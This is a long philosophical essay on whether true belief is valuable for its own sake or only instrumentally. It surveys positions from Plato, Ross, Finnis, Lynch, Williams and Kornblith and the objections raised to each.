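# Whether truth is valuable for its own sake, and what normative claims can rest on it

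## What the question asks

The value of truth is a topic in epistemology, the study of knowledge and rational belief, and in metaethics, the study of the nature of moral and other evaluative claims and whether any of them are true. People criticize one another's beliefs for being false or going beyond the evidence, often even when the beliefs harm nobody. Philosophers disagree about what justifies this criticism. In this debate, "truth" is shorthand for having true beliefs and avoiding false ones. For example, one can ask whether it would be good for someone to be right about the number of pebbles on a beach that nobody has visited.

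### The road to Larissa

In Plato's *Meno* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1924), Socrates compares a guide who knows the way to Larissa with one who has never been there but has a correct opinion about which road to take. Socrates claims that the second will guide travellers just as well as the first. Meno objects that knowledge always finds the right way and right opinion only sometimes does, and Socrates replies that an opinion cannot lead anyone astray while it is right. Meno then wonders why people prize knowledge more. Socrates answers by comparing true opinions to the statues of Daedalus, which in legend ran away unless tied down. He says that true opinions are a fine possession while they stay, but that they slip out of the mind until their owner works out why they are true.

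Much of the later literature takes up Meno's puzzle about knowledge, which Socrates' answer has not settled. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Value* points out that a dogmatist can hold an unsupported true belief more firmly than a reasonable person holds knowledge, since the reasonable person will yield to good counterevidence.

A prior question is whether a true opinion has any value apart from the guidance Socrates praises it for. Suppose two people will never go to Larissa or send anyone there. One is right about which fork leads to the town and the other is wrong, but the difference will never affect either of their lives. Is the first person better off, even slightly? If not, the traveller's true opinion was worth having only because it led to Larissa. If so, there is something good about being right, which is hard to see in the traveller's case because the traveller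 also gets the good of arriving.

### Kinds of value

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines instrumental value as the value a thing has if it brings about something else that is valuable, and final value as the value it has if it is valuable for its own sake. Cash hidden in a mattress is good only for what it can buy. Health is good for what it lets people do, and most people think it is also good for its own sake, so one thing can have both kinds of value. Either kind can be outweighed. If a hospital visit mends a patient's shoulder but gives him meningitis, the visit is a disaster overall, but the mended shoulder still has value. Philosophers call such value *pro tanto*, meaning good as far as it goes. A person can therefore think true belief is good for its own sake without thinking it is good on balance in every case.

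Philosophers long treated "intrinsic" as the opposite of "instrumental". In *Two Distinctions in Goodness* (1983), Christine Korsgaard argued that this conflates two contrasts. One is between final and instrumental goods, or ends and means. The other is between intrinsic goods, which have their value in themselves, and extrinsic goods, which get it from some other source. In *Objective and Unconditioned Value* (2007), Rae Langton accepts the separation but amends the details. A man who values his wedding ring for the sake of his marriage values it neither for itself nor for its effects, so ends and means do not exhaust the ways of valuing. Penicillin had instrumental value for millennia before anybody valued it, so instrumental value is a way for a thing to be good as well as a way for people to value it.

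If the two contrasts are kept separate, a thing can be good for its own sake because of its relation to something else. The standard example, from Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen's *A Distinction in Value*, is a dress that people value because it belonged to Princess Diana. They would not accept an exact copy in its place. The dress's value is extrinsic, since it depends on the dress's history, yet people seem to value the dress for its own sake. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen themselves raise the objection that the dress is only a means to a connection with Diana.

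The combination matters here because truth, too, is a relation. The belief that the left fork leads to Larissa is true because of where the road goes. Move the road, and the same belief in the same head becomes false. So if a true belief is good for its own sake, it is good on account of something outside it, which makes its value final but extrinsic. (One can avoid this by saying that the good thing is the whole state of affairs, the belief together with the road's going where it does. Truth is then internal to the whole, and the value is intrinsic after all.)

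Korsgaard reached final but extrinsic value by a different route, holding that something could be good as an end because a person takes an interest in it. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen object that the "source" of a thing's value is ambiguous. It may mean either the features that make the thing good or whatever makes those features count. They give the example of chess, where the position on the board makes a move legal, but human conventions explain why that position makes it legal. Likewise, a true belief might be good because it is true, while human concern explains why being true counts as good. An argument that moves directly from "good for its own sake" to "good whatever anyone cares about" therefore skips a step.

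### Wanting truth, its worth, and success in inquiry

What people want can differ from what is worth wanting. In Langton's examples, a miser wants money for its own sake, although money is good only as a means, and a child loves a tattered teddy bear that has no value at all. The same distinction applies to truth, and the question "Is truth valuable for its own sake?" can mean at least three different things.

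One question is whether agents in fact want true beliefs for their own sake, and not only for what those beliefs bring them. Something an agent wants in this way has terminal value for that agent. A second question is whether true beliefs are worth wanting for their own sake, whether or not anybody wants them that way. If they are, they have final value. A third question is whether truth is the basic measure of success in inquiry, which is posing and answering questions. If it is, good evidence and careful reasoning count as successes only because they help people get things right.

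*Getting it Right* (Ahlstrom-Vij and Grimm 2012) gives a case in which truth is the measure of an inquiry's success but does not seem valuable for its own sake. Suppose a woman has a large bet on whether the number of people who have ever visited the David Hume memorial is even. Her inquiry succeeds if she gets the right answer and fails otherwise. But she wants the answer only to win the bet, and will happily forget it once she has her money. Nor does the answer look worth having for its own sake. Ahlstrom-Vij and Grimm find it exceptionally hard to imagine a sane and sensible person who thought it was.

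If the bet is cancelled and the woman develops a passion for the question, she wants the truth for its own sake, but it is far from obvious that the truth has become any more worth wanting. Ahlstrom-Vij and Grimm would find her very hard to understand but would not call her mistaken, because they think a truth's significance depends on what people find worth asking. Someone who thinks that worth is independent of human interests could say that she is mistaken.

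Truth can also have final value without being wanted. Langton quotes letters to Kant from Maria von Herbert, a young philosopher in deep grief, who told him that she no longer studied the natural sciences and that she herself had "no need to know them". She had stopped wanting that kind of truth, but if it has final value, her indifference did not remove that value.

Many epistemologists answer only the question about inquiry. Ernest Sosa, quoted in *Conceptions of Epistemic Value* (Perrine 2021), treats truth as the fundamental value within epistemology and adds that it "may or may not be intrinsically valuable absolutely, who knows?" Veritism, the view that true belief is the one fundamental epistemic value and explains the others, is also primarily an answer about inquiry, and a veritist can leave the question about worth open. Even a good argument that inquiry aims at truth does not show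 that anyone ought to inquire.

### Gaining truth and avoiding error

"Truth" is shorthand for two aims that can conflict: believing what is true and avoiding error. The American philosopher William James called them "two separable laws" in *The Will to Believe*. A person who rejects one falsehood may accept another, or may form no belief on the matter. Someone could hold every truth by believing everything, or avoid every error by believing nothing, but either way would fail completely at the other aim. Everyone else has to trade one aim against the other.

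Suppose a true belief has a value of 1, a false belief −*w*, and no belief 0. If a claim has probability *p* on the evidence, believing it has an expected value of *p* − *w*(1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* is greater than *w*/(1 + *w*). The evidence determines *p* but not *w*. Someone who minds error as much as she values truth (*w* = 1) does well to believe any claim that is more likely than not, while someone who minds error nine times as much should believe only claims with a probability above 90 per cent.

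James made a point of this kind against the mathematician W. K. Clifford, who had written that it is wrong "always, everywhere, and for every one" to believe anything on insufficient evidence. James thought that Clifford's rule expressed a private horror of being duped, and he compared it to a general telling his soldiers to stay out of battle forever rather than risk a single wound. He granted that in science little usually depends on deciding early, so it is wise to suspend judgement. He allowed belief ahead of the evidence only when a choice is unavoidable, matters greatly, offers two real possibilities, and cannot be settled by the intellect. But his point that gaining truth and avoiding error are separate aims does not depend on that permission. Anyone who claims that truth is valuable still has to say how bad error is by comparison, because the claim alone does not settle this.

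### Reasons for belief and moral facts

Discussions of value also involve reasons, which can be epistemic or practical. An epistemic reason, usually evidence, supports a belief by bearing on whether it is true. A practical reason supports a belief because of the effects of holding it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* describes a person who must jump a ravine to reach safety and who will lose her nerve if she knows how likely she is to fall short. Her evidence gives her an epistemic reason to doubt that she can easily make the jump, but her safety gives her a practical reason to believe that she can, or at least to get herself to believe it, since some philosophers deny that benefits are ever reasons for belief.

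Reasons also differ in what they depend on. A hypothetical reason depends on a person's aims. A traveller who wants to reach Larissa has a reason to take the left fork, but no longer has it if she stops wanting to go there. A categorical reason applies to people whatever they want. Not everyone believes in categorical reasons. According to PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, "reasons internalists" hold that a consideration can be a reason for someone to act only if it connects suitably with the motives that person would have after ideal deliberation. An internalist can still accept a reason that all rational agents share, but must then show that ideal deliberation would lead all of them to the motive behind it.

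Reasons for belief seem at first to be categorical, meaning that they apply to a person whatever she wants. Suppose a passer-by reads a complete and trustworthy register of visitors to the Hume memorial, and the total is even. She has no bet on the number and no curiosity about it. She still seems to have a reason to believe that it is even, although the belief would serve nothing she wants. Anyone who thinks that all reasons are hypothetical, meaning that they depend on a person's aims, has to explain why she only seems to have this reason or find a hidden aim that the belief serves.

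Moral requirements seem to work the same way, since few people think that enjoying cruelty exempts a man from the reasons against it. This report refers often to three views about morality. Moral realists, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) defines them, think that moral claims purport to report facts and that at least some of them are true. Some accounts add that the facts must be independent of human thought and practice. This report follows them and uses "moral realism" to mean that there are moral facts and that they do not depend on anyone's attitudes.

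The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* raises the worry that requiring moral facts to be mind-independent makes realism trivially false, because the moral status of an act usually depends on somebody's intentions, pleasure or pain. The realist's claim is better put as one about what makes the moral standard correct. On this view, cruelty is wrong even if nobody disapproves of it, although whether an act is cruel depends on minds.

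Moral error theorists agree with realists that moral judgements purport to state moral facts, but deny that any such facts exist. On their view, "Stealing is wrong" fails in the same way as a statement about a witch's powers. PhilPapers lists J. L. Mackie's 1977 work as arguably the most prominent twentieth-century defence of this view. Expressivists disagree with both camps about what a moral judgement is. They are non-cognitivists, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* describes non-cognitivists as thinking that a person who utters a moral sentence typically expresses a state closer to desire or disapproval than to belief.

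### Four positions

James wrote that when someone challenges the claim that finding facts and correcting errors are the supreme goods, a defender of science can only repeat it or point to the other goods that facts and corrections bring. Two of the main positions on the value of truth correspond to these two replies. On the final-value view, true belief is good for its own sake, even when it brings no other benefit. On the instrumental view, true belief is good only because it helps people get other things that matter to them, and the rules of good belief bind them for the same reason.

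Defenders of the other two positions reject the choice. Constitutivists hold that aiming at truth is part of what it is to believe something, so anyone who has beliefs is already answerable to truth. On the remaining view, truth is a standard for judging beliefs, much as the rules of chess are a standard for judging moves, and by itself it gives no reason to meet it to a person who does not care about doing so. Some of these positions are partly compatible. An instrumentalist, for example, can accept that truth has no authority of its own and still hold that nearly everyone has good reason to care about it.

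Whether epistemic reasons are categorical matters a great deal for morality. Some philosophers reject moral facts because such facts would entail categorical reasons. That objection fails if the passer-by at the memorial has a categorical reason to believe what the register shows. If her reason is only hypothetical, or no more than a rule of the game, realists cannot cite it as an example of a categorical reason. A few error theorists reject categorical reasons of both kinds, moral and epistemic. PhilPapers lists Bart Streumer as one, and his error theory covers all irreducibly normative facts.

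The choice of position also limits what anyone can infer about the wants of rational agents. An agent that acts on its beliefs needs many true ones, whatever it is trying to do, as the traveller needs the right road. That need gives truth only instrumental value. A perfectly rational agent can still ignore every truth that has no bearing on its ends, and even prefer a useful falsehood, as the person at the ravine might. To show that all rational agents must want truth for its own sake, a philosopher would have to show that truth has final value and that rational agents want whatever has final value, or else derive a desire of the believer from the aim of belief.

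## The view that true belief is good for its own sake

Philosophers who think that true belief is good for its own sake disagree about whether all true beliefs have this value or only some, and few think the value is large. Thalos (2013), in *Truth deserves to be believed*, separates truth from usefulness more sharply than most. She argues that truth deserves belief only if our reason to believe it does not depend on any practical benefit. Others claim only that true belief has some value beyond its practical benefits.

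### The desire to understand

Aristotle begins the *Metaphysics* by claiming that all human beings by nature desire to know. As evidence he mentions the pleasure people take in their senses, especially sight, even when they have no use for what they see. He also thinks people began to philosophise out of wonder, and only once they had the necessities of life, so they cannot have been doing it to get those necessities. Jonathan Lear, quoted at length in Grimm's *Epistemic Goals and Epistemic Values* (2008), takes the desire to be a response to puzzlement. Humans ask why the sun sets and the moon rises, but we can imagine creatures who watch the same pattern and learn to expect it without ever asking why it occurs.

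So far this is a claim about what people want, and people want many things that are not worth wanting. Aristotle can go further because he thinks that a good human life consists in exercising characteristically human capacities well, and he ranks understanding among the highest of them. Someone who does not share that picture of human nature will need another argument. (A taste for revenge may be natural too.)

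W. D. Ross gives an argument in *The Right and the Good* (1930) that does not start from what people want. He imagines two states of the universe with equal virtue and pleasure, and with the pleasure going to the virtuous to the same extent in both. The only difference is that people in one state understand the nature and laws of the universe far better. Ross thinks nobody can doubt that that state is better, and he concludes that knowledge is good in itself, as are virtue, pleasure, and the allocation of pleasure to the virtuous.

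Many people share Ross's judgement, but it is hard to know why they do. Understanding usually brings pleasure and power over one's surroundings, and readers may still be counting those benefits even though Ross's example excludes them. The example also concerns understanding of the laws of nature, which is much grander than a true belief about a road. Ross saw this second problem. He admitted that knowing how many storeys a building has might seem worthless, but decided on reflection that even here right opinion is a better state of mind than wrong opinion, and knowledge better than either. He did not argue for this, so he gave someone who reflects and disagrees no reason to change her mind.

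### Finnis's self-refutation argument

The legal philosopher John Finnis tried to do better than an appeal to intuition. In *Scepticism, Self-Refutation, and the Good of Truth* (1977), he concedes that nobody can prove that truth is a good, because he thinks the claim is self-evident. He tries to show instead that anyone who seriously denies it is inconsistent. He takes the method from the error theorist J. L. Mackie, who had classified the ways a statement can refute itself. Descartes, for example, cannot coherently assert that he is not thinking, because asserting something involves thinking it.

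Brandon (1982), in *Quantifiers and the Pursuit of Truth*, reproduces Finnis's argument in full. Its premises concern anyone who seriously asserts something, which we can call *p*:

1. In asserting *p*, she commits herself to the claim that she is asserting *p*.
2. She also commits herself to whatever follows from the fact that she is asserting *p*.
3. It follows from that fact that she believes *p*.
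4. It follows that she thinks *p* worth asserting.
5. It follows that she thinks *p* worth asserting because it is true.
6. It follows that she believes truth is a good worth pursuing.

Let *p* be the claim that truth is not a good worth pursuing. By premise 3, the speaker believes that truth is not a good. By premise 6, she believes that it is. Her assertion therefore commits her to contradictory beliefs. Some readers who dispute other parts of Finnis's theory accept this argument. *Does Finnis Get Natural Rights for Everyone?*, for example, treats knowledge as the only one of his basic goods that is beyond dispute, on the ground that anyone who denied it was a good would have to assert the denial as true.

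The argument depends almost entirely on premise 6. Finnis says that premises 4 and 5 prepare the way for it, but Brandon points out that they do not support it, since all six premises are independent assumptions. Brandon is willing to grant 4 and 5, since it is odd to say "*p*, but I don't think *p* is worth asserting". They imply that nobody can coherently assert that no truth matters at all. Premise 6, however, does not specify whether all truths are worth having or only some. The claim that some are is plausible, but hardly anyone has denied it. Finnis makes clear elsewhere that he means all truths, and a speaker can care whether her present claim is true without committing herself to that.

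A person can also care about a truth without caring about it for its own sake. Suppose a woman wants to stop a friend from wasting his life on trivia, so she tells him that truth is not good for its own sake. She thinks her claim is worth asserting because it is true, since a false warning would not help him. But she wants him to have this truth as a means to a better life. This is consistent with what she told him, so the argument does not refute someone who denies only that truth is good for its own sake.

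Even if premise 6 were true in the strongest sense, it would establish only what the speaker believes. If Descartes asserted that he was not thinking, his assertion would make the claim false, but asserting that truth is not a good guarantees at most that the speaker also believes the opposite, and that belief might be wrong. Barry Stroud made a general objection of this kind in 1968, arguing that a sceptic can admit that we must believe something and still doubt whether it is so. Stern (2017), in *Silencing the Sceptic?*, thinks the objection is weaker in ethics, where many people already hold that values depend on our attitudes. If being valuable just is being something that agents must value, then showing that they must value truth is enough to show that it is valuable. But Finnis wants to show that truth is objectively good, so he cannot use this reply.

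According to Kramer, in *What Good is Truth?* (1992), Finnis allowed that the sceptic's self-disqualification does not by itself establish that knowledge is good, and thought only that it should persuade sceptics to "cut short idle doubting". Even that conclusion is too strong, because the argument shows only that a person who joins a serious discussion cares about getting at least one thing right.

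### Integrity and inquiry

In *True to Life* (2004), Michael Lynch bases the value of truth on what a good life requires. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, he holds that intellectual integrity is essential to a flourishing life, and that integrity includes caring about the truth for its own sake. A scientist who gives up her favourite theory only when keeping it would embarrass her has little integrity, even if she always gives it up at the right time. Lynch also thinks that a healthy democracy needs citizens who care about truth in this way.

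The argument from integrity makes a good case for caring about truth, but it is less clear that it makes a case for truth itself. An honest historian might weigh all the evidence and still, through bad luck that nobody ever discovers, reach a false conclusion. She would have as much integrity as if she had been right, so if integrity were all that mattered, she would be no worse off for missing the truth. Lynch does have an answer, because he also holds that believing the truth is itself part of a flourishing life. Grimm reports that Lynch calls this a "constitutive value" and regards it as very close to intrinsic value, since both make a thing worth caring about for its own sake. But the historian's case shows that this claim needs support beyond the argument from integrity.

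Paul Horwich defends a more general principle: "It is desirable to believe what is true and only what is true." He means it to cover every truth, but the value is only *pro tanto*, so one should not bother to find out a truth when the drawbacks of doing so outweigh the truth's value.

Horwich can say this without treating truth as anything mysterious. He is a minimalist, someone who thinks that calling a belief true adds little to the belief itself. For him, the word "true" lets us state in one sentence that it is desirable to believe that snow is white only if snow is white, that the left fork leads to Larissa only if it does, and so on without end. But a minimalist need not share his view of the value of true belief. *Truths are Valuable, Truth isn't* (auf der Straße 2013) also defends minimalism, but denies that people pursue truth for its own sake at all.

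In *A New Argument for the Non-Instrumental Value of Truth* (2023), Veli Mitova finds it odd that many philosophers treat truth as the ultimate standard of correctness for intellectual activity, while most also think it is only instrumentally valuable. (This is less odd if truth is only the measure of success in inquiry, since, as Duncan Pritchard notes, that role does not make truth good simpliciter.) Mitova argues that inquiry is non-instrumentally valuable and that truth, as its goal, inherits some of this value.

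She supports the claim about inquiry by appealing to epistemic injustice, the wrong of treating someone unfairly as a knower, as when a jury dismisses a witness because of her accent. People shut out of inquiry in this way plausibly lose something worth having, even if the answers would have been no use to them. The claim that truth inherits its value from inquiry is more surprising, since we usually think that a pursuit gets its value from its goal. In games, however, the goal can get its value from the pursuit. We have little reason to want a ball in a net, except that football is worth playing. If truth is like that, its value is final but, like the value of Princess Diana's dress, comes from something else.

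The comparison with games also raises a difficulty. Football would be just as good with a slightly different goal, but inquiry would hardly be worth anything if it aimed at something other than truth. This suggests that inquiry is valuable because of truth, in which case it would be circular to say that truth gets its value from inquiry. Mitova claims that truth inherits only *some* of its value from inquiry, which leaves her room to reply, but the rest would then need another source. Her view also seems to assign no value to a true belief that someone picks up without inquiring, or to the result of an inquiry that was not worth conducting.

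### Grains of sand and passengers' names

The main objection to all these views concerns truths of this last kind. Ernest Sosa imagines someone at the beach who scoops up a handful of sand and counts the grains. She gains a true belief, but it does not seem to do her any good. Christian Piller describes the first ten passengers who fly on a certain route to Bydgoszcz, in Poland, with untied shoelaces and within seventeen weeks of their birthdays. There is a fact about what the third letter of each one's surname is, but nobody has any reason to care about it.

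These cases are a better test than truths that harm the believer, because a harm can outweigh a real value. In the sand case, only the bother of counting could outweigh the value of knowing the truth. Levin, in *Intellectually virtuous inquirer and the practical value of truth*, follows Pritchard in raising a related problem for veritism. Someone who values truths as such should apparently prefer an easy inquiry that is sure to produce many trivial truths to a serious one that might produce nothing.

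Horwich, Lynch and Jonathan Kvanvig reply that every truth has a little value, and that we overlook it because our time is limited and we have better things to do. Kvanvig asks what would be ideal for a being without such limits. The traditional answer is omniscience, which includes knowing how many grains there are. Wrenn, in *Truth is not (very) Intrinsically Valuable*, imagines one being who believes every truth and another who believes all but the pointless ones, and he admits that the first seems better. Grimm is less persuaded. He thinks immortality would be dreary if it made counting the motes of dust on his desk worthwhile, and he adds that what perfects God need not perfect us.

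Wrenn's own objection is based on a trade in which someone endures a ten-minute headache to gain pointless truths. Suppose each pointless truth has some fixed value *v*, and the headache has a disvalue *c*. Then more than *c*/*v* pointless truths are worth the headache, and a person who refuses the trade is making a mistake. Wrenn thinks refusing would not be a mistake for any number of pointless truths, even a billion. By contrast, someone who would not give up one bite of cake to save the *Mona Lisa* really is undervaluing beauty. Wrenn concludes that truth is at best the least valuable of all intrinsic goods, and that the simplest explanation is that *v* is zero.

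One could reply that each additional pointless truth is worth less than the last. If each adds half as much as the one before, the total never reaches 2*v*, which may well be less than *c*. Wrenn sets this reply aside on the ground that intrinsic value should depend only on a thing's own characteristics, not on how many other truths the person already believes. But someone who thinks that the value of truth is final and extrinsic has no reason to accept that restriction. I put little weight on anyone's intuitions about a billion trivial truths, though without them it is hard to see what supports the claim that a single one has value.

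Another reply concedes that truths about the sand lack this value and restricts it to truths that answer a worthwhile question. Alvin Goldman, for instance, revised his account of epistemic value to cover true belief only on "topics of interest". Grimm uses an analogy to explain how such a truth can still be good for its own sake. He wants to read *Don Quixote* for its own sake because it is funny and poignant, but it does not follow that he has any interest in reading the small print of a Sears catalogue. Similarly, we may want to know for its own sake why the tides rise and fall, because the tides puzzle us, and have no interest in a random telephone number.

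This reply fits most people's reactions, but it may seem to make truth irrelevant. If the good thing is the relief of puzzlement, then a satisfying myth about the tides would serve as well as the correct explanation, so long as nobody found out. Defenders of the reply therefore have to say that the good thing is having the question answered correctly. They can then accept that being true is not enough to make a belief valuable. Hutchinson, in *Why can't what is true be valuable?*, points out that truth can still explain the value, just as smoking explains why someone has cancer although many smokers never get it. What makes a question worthwhile remains open. If the answer is human interest, as Ahlstrom-Vij and Grimm suggested about the Hume memorial, then the value of truth depends on us, though truth may still be valuable for its own sake.

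Nick Treanor, in *Trivial Truths and the Aim of Inquiry* (2014), thinks the objection wrongly counts each true sentence as one unit of truth, so that the passengers' letters and a law of physics come out equal. But a sentence can be more or less complicated than the truth it expresses. Piller's long description picks out only ten letters, which would take at most 47 bits to record, while the short sentence "The universe is expanding" describes an enormous number of galaxies. If the belief about the universe contains far more truth than the belief about the letters, a person who wants as much truth as possible has good reason to prefer it.

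Treanor's point deals well with Levin's problem about choosing between inquiries, provided that there is a suitable measure of how much truth a belief contains. Counting bits is not suitable, because a complete record of the position of every grain on a beach would take far more bits than any law of physics and still be dull. A measure that ranks the law higher has to give extra weight to something like generality, and a critic may suspect that this weighting still depends on human interest. Treanor's point also doesn't help with Wrenn's headache example, since a billion small truths should amount to a good deal of truth on any measure that allows them to be added together.

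### Williams's genealogy

In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), Bernard Williams asks how people could have come to value truthfulness for itself if it began as something useful. He imagines a small, simple society whose members are in different places at different times and so learn different things. For example, someone on the hill can see whether a predator is coming when someone by the river can't. They all gain by pooling what they know, which requires them to form their beliefs carefully and report them sincerely.

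However, each of them will sometimes gain by lying or by not bothering to check. If they valued truthfulness only for its results, each would abandon it whenever it did not benefit him, and the others, knowing this, would stop relying on what he told them. So the practice is useful to everyone only if most people value it for more than its usefulness. This is why Williams claims, in a passage Hutchinson quotes, that no human society can get by with "a purely instrumental conception" of the value of these dispositions.

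Whether this vindicates the value or only explains why people believe in it depends on what one wanted to vindicate. Wrenn collects several explanations of the second kind. Goldman and Erik Olsson conjecture that people come to treat a reliable means as valuable in its own right, and psychologists have found that people come to like a neutral thing that regularly accompanies something they already like. If true beliefs regularly accompany success, we would come to care about truth for its own sake whether or not it had such value. Williams's story would also work in a world where truth had no value in itself, so it weakens the support that Ross and Kvanvig can draw from their intuitions.

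Williams would reject this test. For him, something has intrinsic value if people need to treat it as intrinsically valuable and can, on reflection, make sense of doing so by connecting it with other things they care about, such as trust. The second condition matters because a useful origin is not enough. John Stuart Mill gave a similar account of money, which people first want for what it buys and then for itself. A miser who learns this has reason to reconsider, since money he never spends does nothing for him. A truthful person who learns Williams's account has no such reason, because on that account truthfulness is useful only among people who value it for more than its results.

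That does vindicate her attitude, at least in matters where people depend on one another's word. It applies to a belief about the number of grains of sand only if somebody asks her how many there are. It also leaves open whether a true belief would be worth having for someone who lived alone, had everything she needed, and would never be asked anything.

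## The view that true belief matters because it is useful

Epistemic instrumentalists think a true belief is worth having only if it serves one of the believer's ends, and they would say the same about the person who lives alone and is never asked anything. They also think epistemic norms, which are rules of good belief such as "believe what your evidence supports", matter only if following them serves the believer's ends. For them, someone who ignores the evidence is like a carpenter who lets his chisels go blunt, because he is doing badly at something his own projects require.

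The main attraction of the view is how little it assumes. Ross had to claim that knowledge is good in itself. Instrumentalists need only two facts and one principle. The facts are that people have ends and that some ways of forming beliefs serve those ends better than others. The principle is that people have reason to take the means to their ends. Scientists can study the facts, and nearly everyone already accepts the principle, although critics ask where its authority comes from and suspect a regress. James Willoughby, himself an instrumentalist, says in *Against Universal Epistemic Instrumentalism* (2023) that the promise of staying within the natural world is perhaps the central motive for holding the view.

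### Kornblith's argument

The philosopher W. V. Quine called the study of epistemic norms "the technology of truth-seeking". An engineer can explain how to build a bridge without saying whether anyone should want one, and Quine thought an epistemologist could do the same for truth. Hilary Kornblith objected that this leaves out the most important part, which is what makes true beliefs special, since somebody could just as well devise a technology for acquiring false ones. Saying that the norms apply to people who happen to want the truth does not help much, because then anyone can escape the norms by not wanting it.

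Kornblith's own proposal, in *Epistemic Normativity* (1993), relies on whatever desires a person has. McGrath, in *Kornblith on Epistemic Normativity*, reconstructs the argument in roughly these steps:

1. Some beings have desires and use their beliefs to weigh the costs and benefits of different ways of fulfilling them.
2. Any such being has a practical reason to want beliefs that will help it fulfil its desires.
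3. True beliefs help with this, whatever the desires are.
4. So any such being has a practical reason to want true beliefs.
5. So it also has a practical reason to want ways of forming beliefs that tend to produce true ones, and epistemic norms tell it to form beliefs in those ways.

Kornblith gives the example of choosing between two toasters. The buyer has to work out the consequences of each purchase, decide how much she values them, and calculate which purchase is better. If her beliefs are true, she finds out which toaster serves her interests better, whether she cares about toast, money or impressing her guests. Many other beliefs feed into the calculation, so she has reason to want those to be true as well. A related theorem in decision theory shows that, under certain assumptions, looking at free evidence before choosing never lowers the expected value of the choice. Kornblith's argument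 doesn't depend on anything specific to humans, so it would apply equally to an alien or a machine that acted on its beliefs.

If the argument works, epistemic norms apply to anyone who has any desires at all, even someone indifferent to truth. The norms would also be the same for everyone. Kornblith contrasts his view with Stephen Stich's suggestion that people should form beliefs in whatever way best promotes the things they value for their own sake. Under Stich's rule, people with different values would have to follow different norms, and it would sometimes be right to believe a comforting falsehood.

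McGrath thinks Kornblith shows that we have good reason to want true beliefs, but not that we have more reason to want them than to follow Stich's rule. Kornblith assumes that a way of forming beliefs that promotes happiness will produce mostly false beliefs. But it might produce true beliefs about oncoming cars, steep drops and toasters, and flattering or popular ones about oneself, politics and religion. Someone who formed beliefs this way would get most of the benefits Kornblith describes, plus some others.

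Kornblith could answer that nobody is able to follow such a policy. A person usually needs to know the truth to tell when a falsehood would be useful, and by then it may be too late to believe the falsehood. McGrath allows that this may be right, but points out that it depends on psychology. If people can keep their useful errors from affecting their practical decisions, the mixed policy may serve their desires better.

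### Max and the television series

Thomas Kelly raised the best-known objection to instrumentalism in 2003. He defines two kinds of rationality in passages quoted in *Against Epistemic Teleology, Pt. 1* (2011). A person displays epistemic rationality when she believes what her evidence strongly supports and doesn't believe what it makes improbable. She displays instrumental rationality when she takes the means to her ends. Kelly denies that epistemic rationality is a kind of instrumental rationality, because a person can have strong evidence for something even when believing it would serve none of her ends.

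The standard example is Charles Côté-Bouchard's version of one of Kelly's cases. Max has missed the final episode of his favourite television series, which revealed whether a certain character dies. He plans to watch the repeat after work and badly wants not to know the ending before then. A colleague who thinks Max has already seen it comes up to him and shouts that the character died. Max now seems to have a reason to believe that the character died, even though the belief will spoil his evening and serves no aim of his. (He will probably believe it whether he wants to or not, but the question is whether he would be making a mistake if he somehow managed not to.)

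Kelly also describes cases in which a person has nothing to lose by believing the truth but does not care about it. Kelly himself has no interest in whether Bertrand Russell was left-handed. If he stumbles on strong evidence that Russell was, he thinks he has strong reasons to believe it, the same reasons he would have had if he had gone looking for that evidence. The passer-by who reads the register at the Hume memorial is in the same position. Philosophers call these cases of epistemic indifference, and Kelly's argument the "too few reasons" objection, because instrumentalism seems to allow for fewer reasons for belief than there are.

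Hannon and Woodard pose a dilemma for instrumentalists in *The Construction of Epistemic Normativity*. If following epistemic norms is always useful, instrumentalists must explain why it seems to do Max nothing but harm. If it is only sometimes useful, they must explain why the norms seem to apply to everyone all the time. Most instrumentalists have tried to show that it is always useful. This is hard, as Sharadin (2018) explains in *Epistemic instrumentalism and the reason to believe in accord with the evidence*, because if the reason to follow the evidence depends on interests that vary from person to person, we should not expect everybody to have it.

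### Later uses, good habits and shared aims

Mark Schroeder replies that a truth that is useless now might matter later. Somebody Max likes may want to talk about the ending that afternoon, or a radio station may offer a prize for knowing it. One error can also lead to others. In Schroeder's example, Mary wants new shoes, and a mistake about the number of Jupiter's moons might lead her into further mistakes until she has trouble getting the shoes.

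Hannon and Woodard find it hard to believe that such a chain exists for every error, including a baseless belief that the number of stars is even. But even if the chain always exists, the reply has a problem, because there is also some chance that ignoring the evidence will help Max, and we do not normally think this gives him a reason to ignore it. So Willoughby argues that Schroeder has to explain why the remote benefits of following the evidence count when so many other remote benefits seem not to. Schroeder's explanation is roughly that reasons a person has just because she is engaged in some activity, such as believing, are especially important. But if being a believer already gives Max a reason to follow the evidence, we no longer need the story about the radio prize.

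Another reply appeals to the usefulness of the habit of following the evidence. Willoughby attributes a view of this kind to Kornblith. As Adam Leite, who is not an instrumentalist, explains it, a person's goals are served best overall if she accepts norms that favour believing on good evidence even when she gains nothing by it in the particular case. For example, an accountant who guesses when nothing depends on the figures may find it hard to stop when something does.

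Critics compare this with rule utilitarianism, the theory that right actions are those required by the most beneficial rules. Hannon and Woodard ask why a person should follow a generally useful rule when she knows it will do no good on this occasion, since that seems like following a usually reliable map despite having good reason to think it will lead her astray. An instrumentalist can reply that breaking the rule now would weaken the habit. To address this reply, Willoughby imagines that Max has good evidence that he is about to die. Max has a minute of work left, lives next door, and wants only to watch the episode unspoiled. A weaker habit would have almost no time to hurt him. If he still has a strong reason to believe his colleague, the value of the habit does not explain that reason.

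McGrath raises an objection that also applies to ordinary cases. He separates the question of why we should care about following epistemic norms in general from the question of how a particular piece of evidence gives someone a reason to believe a particular thing. Kornblith's argument mostly addresses the first. It might be extended to the second if a reason to have a policy is also a reason to follow it each time it applies, but McGrath's seatbelt example suggests that the reason to follow it can be much weaker than the reason to have it. He has a strong reason to be someone who wears a seatbelt in moving cars. When he moves his car a few metres from the driveway to a quiet street, that policy gives him some reason to wear one, but mild discomfort might outweigh it.

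Reasons from evidence are different. Suppose McGrath thinks his cat is outside, and then turns and sees it asleep on the bookshelf. The cat in front of him gives him a very strong reason to give up his belief. It would be peculiar for him to mention the long-run advantages of reliable beliefs. So the habit reply supplies a reason in most cases, but that reason seems too weak and of the wrong sort.

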